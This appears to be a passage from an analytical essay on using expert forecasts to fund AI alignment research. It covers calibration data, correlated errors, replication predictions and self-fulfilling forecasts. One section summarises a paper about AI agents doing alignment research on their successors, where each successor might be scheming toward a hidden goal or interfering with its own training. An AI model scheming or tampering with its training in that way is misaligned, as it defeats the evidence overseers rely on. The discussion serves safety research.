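| The treatment shows the intended benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits enough patients | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The trial finishes on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The leaders were too optimistic about their own treatments, but their forecasts still helped distinguish successful trials from unsuccessful ones. When one of each was compared, the leader of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about 76% of the time. Subtracting 16 percentage points from every forecast would have improved the Brier score from 0.25 to about 0.22. Insiders' estimates may therefore contain useful information despite their optimism, and it would be a mistake to discard them.

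The trial leaders' forecasts of timing were much worse. They scored 0.52, where lower is better, while predicting the usual share of trials that finish on time would have scored 0.14. If debate researchers are anything like trial leaders, a funder should be more sceptical of the dates they give than of their belief that debate can work.

However, an organiser can't simply subtract 16 points from the debate researchers' estimates. That correction comes from trials with a success rate of 43%, and it would turn a forecast of 10% into a negative number. Researchers also define a trial's main outcome in advance and can learn from thousands of earlier trials, but alignment agendas have neither a predefined outcome nor such a record.

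### Published findings

The repliCATS project is the largest test of the IDEA protocol on research. Its participants judged whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study with new data. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that small groups usually assessed a claim in under half an hour, and that together they assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months.

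The project began with a trial on 25 claims from earlier replication projects. The results were already public, so some participants may have known them. The main test came later, when other teams had repeated 37 of the studies. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) reports how repliCATS did on these. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes how further groups judged preprints about COVID-19, and reviews earlier forecasts by surveys and prediction markets. The table gives the share of claims for which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%.

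| Forecasters | What they judged | Claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| repliCATS, first trial | Published findings whose replication results were public | 25 | 84% |
| repliCATS, main test | Published findings | 37 | 68% |
| repliCATS, experienced groups | COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 61% |
| repliCATS, beginners | COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% |
| Earlier prediction markets | Published findings | 103 | 73% |
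| Surveys and markets | Whether established theories held in a new context | 22 | 50% |

The 68% is the middle result from several ways of combining the answers, with results ranging from 59% to 78%. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives 76% for repliCATS, but that figure comes from the best-performing measure. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, the project's dataset includes 38 ways of pooling the judgments, and nobody could have known beforehand which would perform best.

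Experienced groups expected 65% of the findings in the COVID-19 preprints to hold up, and 66% did. They had much more trouble predicting which ones. Somebody who answered "yes" to every claim would have been right 66% of the time, more often than the experienced groups were. The participants evidently knew the base rate of their field, perhaps because social scientists had already run several large replication projects, but a debate panel would have no base rate to use.

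The last row matters most for alignment. Repeating a study tests whether a result will recur under nearly the same conditions. Applying an established theory in a new context is closer to asking whether a method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. The forecasters did no better than chance on tests of the second kind. Twenty-two tests are too few to prove that experts always fail at this, but the result is consistent with the near-chance performance of researchers who tried to predict which AI idea would win.

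Seniority didn't make the forecasters in cancer biology accurate either. The experts in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* had published an average of 90 papers each. They forecast the results of five attempts to repeat experiments on mice, and correctly predicted whether the original effect would reappear only 30% of the time. None of the five attempts succeeded, so the experts erred in the same direction, by trusting their field's published results too much.

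### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions and leaves the ones that people have in common. Suppose each of N experts makes an error with variance σ², the average squared size of the error, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. To find the variance of their average, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, each of which is rσ², and divide by N²:

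variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N.

Adding experts shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't affect the first, so the variance of the panel's average can't fall below r times the variance of a single expert. The next table shows how many independent experts a panel is equivalent to.

| Correlation between errors | Panel of 12 | Panel of 272 | Limit for any panel |
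|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 272 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Nobody has measured r for alignment researchers. They read the same papers, work for a handful of employers and often live in the same few cities, so an r of 0.4 wouldn't be surprising.

An organiser can't detect shared error by comparing the experts' answers, because the spread between answers reflects only the errors they don't share. If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation r, the variance between answers is (1 − r)σ² on average, so for a given σ, experts agree more closely when they share more of their error. With twelve experts and a correlation of 0.8, an analyst who estimated the panel's accuracy from its spread would expect its average answer to have a typical error of 0.13σ, when the true figure is 0.90σ, seven times as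 large.

This has happened even to physicists. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* charts the values that a group of specialists recommended for the speed of light. For over two decades, their stated range of uncertainty didn't include the value physicists now accept.

The remedy is to recruit people who are likely to make different mistakes. If the errors of a twelve-person panel have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the panel's average is 0.45σ², and adding any number of similar experts can't bring it below 0.40σ². Adding just one equally accurate outsider whose error is unrelated to theirs lowers the variance of a plain average to 0.39σ². If the organiser knew the correlations and gave the outsider 31% of the weight, the variance would fall to 0.31σ². It is hard to find someone who knows enough about debate to be that accurate but hasn't picked up any of the field's assumptions,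 though a cryptographer or an experimental psychologist might come close.

### Evidence produced by AI

The same arithmetic applies to the research that a panel reads. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do most of the alignment research on their successors. At each stage, the agents and their human colleagues estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The paper, which Pfau and Irving helped write, argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

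In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each offering evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. Together the papers would be very reassuring if they were independent. But they might all depend on one theory of how AI systems behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. Now suppose that after reading them all, you still think there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, which would make all ten papers worthless. Then the chance of scheming is

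0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10,

a hundred times higher. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would make almost no difference.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error: agents with the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that relies on common methods and concepts. They add that the pattern of shared errors can change suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail together.

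Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method as one way to improve human judgment of such research, but doubt that it would be enough. That seems right if the panel only reads the papers and gives a number. A panel could do more if the organiser asked about shared assumptions directly. Before estimating whether debate will work, the experts could list the assumptions that the main experiments share, give the chance that each is false, and say what they would believe if it were. This can't catch an assumption that nobody on the panel has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A panel of physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed that it existed, and very few would have listed it as an assumption.

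### Leaving room for surprise

Theoretical computer scientists also hold shared beliefs of this kind, including one about how fast large matrices can be multiplied. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to some power. Decades of work lowered that exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to end up at 2.

An answer such as 2.25 would count against some forecasters much more than others. A theorist who put 50% on exactly 2 and spread the rest evenly up to 2.37 would have a 90% range that contained it. The 90% range of a theorist who was 95% sure of 2 would miss it. Both would give 2 as their best guess, so an organiser who collected only best guesses couldn't tell them apart.

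A yes-or-no question offers less protection. The best-known polls in the field are about whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked 100 theorists in 2002, and 61% thought P and NP were different. The share rose to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, though nobody had proved anything decisive in between. Part of the rise came from people forming an opinion, since 22 of the first 100 had given none.

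P versus NP is still open, so nobody can score these polls. But an organiser can check whether a theorist's beliefs fit together. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a certain logic problem, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many other results assume it, and it would have to be false if P equalled NP. Imagine a theorist who gives a 5% chance that P equals NP, and a 90% chance that the hypothesis is true if they differ. On learning only that the hypothesis is false, the theorist should give P = NP a probability of

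0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.34.

A theorist who refused to change their estimate that much might have started out much surer than 95%, or might think that the algorithm behind the refutation gave little reason to expect a truly fast one. Either explanation would be reasonable, but a panel should have to give one. If experts' probabilities don't change when a related belief turns out to be false, we can fairly ask what those probabilities depend on.

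Theorists' opinions still have some value as evidence. They seem less reliable than they are because people talk more about conjectures that are refuted than about those that turn out as expected. Old forecasts of how fast research moves deserve more suspicion. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI little chance of the Olympiad gold medal it reached in 2025, and anyone who estimated in 2022 when an open problem would be solved probably assumed that human mathematicians would solve it.

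The debate sheet has the same weakness. The panel uses it to estimate how likely researchers are to have a proof and a matching training run by the end of 2029. An AI system might find the proof in a month, or prove that no such guarantee is possible, and either result would make the estimates out of date. So the organisers should say in advance which events would trigger a new vote. They wouldn't have to repeat the whole procedure, because experts who have already studied the questions could read a short briefing and send in new private estimates within days.

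### When the forecast changes the outcome

Most forecasts have no effect on what they predict. A wind expert's estimate, for example, doesn't make turbines cheaper. But a panel's forecast about debate might decide whether that agenda gets any money. Suppose debate has a 30% chance of success with a grant and a 5% chance without one, and the funder supports anything above 20%. Debate gets the grant if the panel says 30% and gets nothing if the panel says 5%, so either forecast would turn out to be right. After many such decisions, both kinds of panel would look perfectly calibrated, even though the panels that said 5% would have kept a lot of good research from being funded.

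Asking for both probabilities, with and without the grant, partly solves the problem, because the funder can then see that the money makes a difference of 25 percentage points. But the organisers can score only one of the two forecasts, and if the funder always picks the highest-rated agendas, nobody learns whether panels are too harsh on the rest. The funder could instead choose by lottery among agendas near the cut-off. Over many grants, the organisers could then check both kinds of forecast on similar agendas. This would take years, because there are only a few dozen alignment agendas, and it wouldn't help if researchers left a field because of a published low estimate.

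### A number in place of a test

Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate change and nuclear reactors, warns that elicitation is not an easy substitute for doing the science. He says it works only where somebody has predictive expertise, which is different from knowing a lot about the subject. The more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more he doubts that such expertise exists. By that standard, a debate panel's judgment is most reliable on the accuracy test, less reliable on adoption by developers, and least reliable on whether people will lose control to AI by 2050.

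He generally prefers to show the range of the experts' answers without combining them, especially when they hold different models of the problem. He says analysts should never use a combined distribution in a nonlinear calculation. For example, suppose one expert gives debate a 90% chance of working and a 90% chance of adoption if it works, and another gives 10% for both. The first expert's answers imply an 81% chance that debate will work and be adopted, and the second's imply 1%, for an average of 41%. An analyst who averaged the answers to each question first would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

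Defenders of elicitation usually reply to critics that decisions depend on expert guesses anyway. Colson and Cooke point out that policymakers often turn to experts because data and models rarely give them everything they need. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data*, from the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, acknowledges that much of the laboratory's own advice relies on experts' figures, often reported as single numbers. Readers can't tell from these how confident the experts were, so important decisions may depend on estimates that the experts themselves would call very uncertain.

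Morgan's own evidence supports this reply. He describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words such as "likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 among them. A funder who asks for words to avoid false precision could end up with something much worse. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan also accepts that elicitation can give valuable guidance when a decision can't wait for the research, and calls it a valuable addition to other evidence.

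The reply works only when the choice is between a stated guess and an unstated one. Often a funder could also pay for an experiment, and a credible-looking forecast of 31% can make the experiment seem unnecessary. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and replication results, so prices accounted for about 18% of the variation in results. They conclude that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting the result.

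When a test of debate could finish before the grant decision, the funder should pay for the test and use the panel to help design it. If the test would take longer, the funder can use the panel's estimate to guide a first grant and hold back the rest of the money until the results arrive. No experiment can settle the 2050 question in time. An estimate on that question lets other people see and dispute the funder's assumptions, but it is very weak evidence about what will happen.
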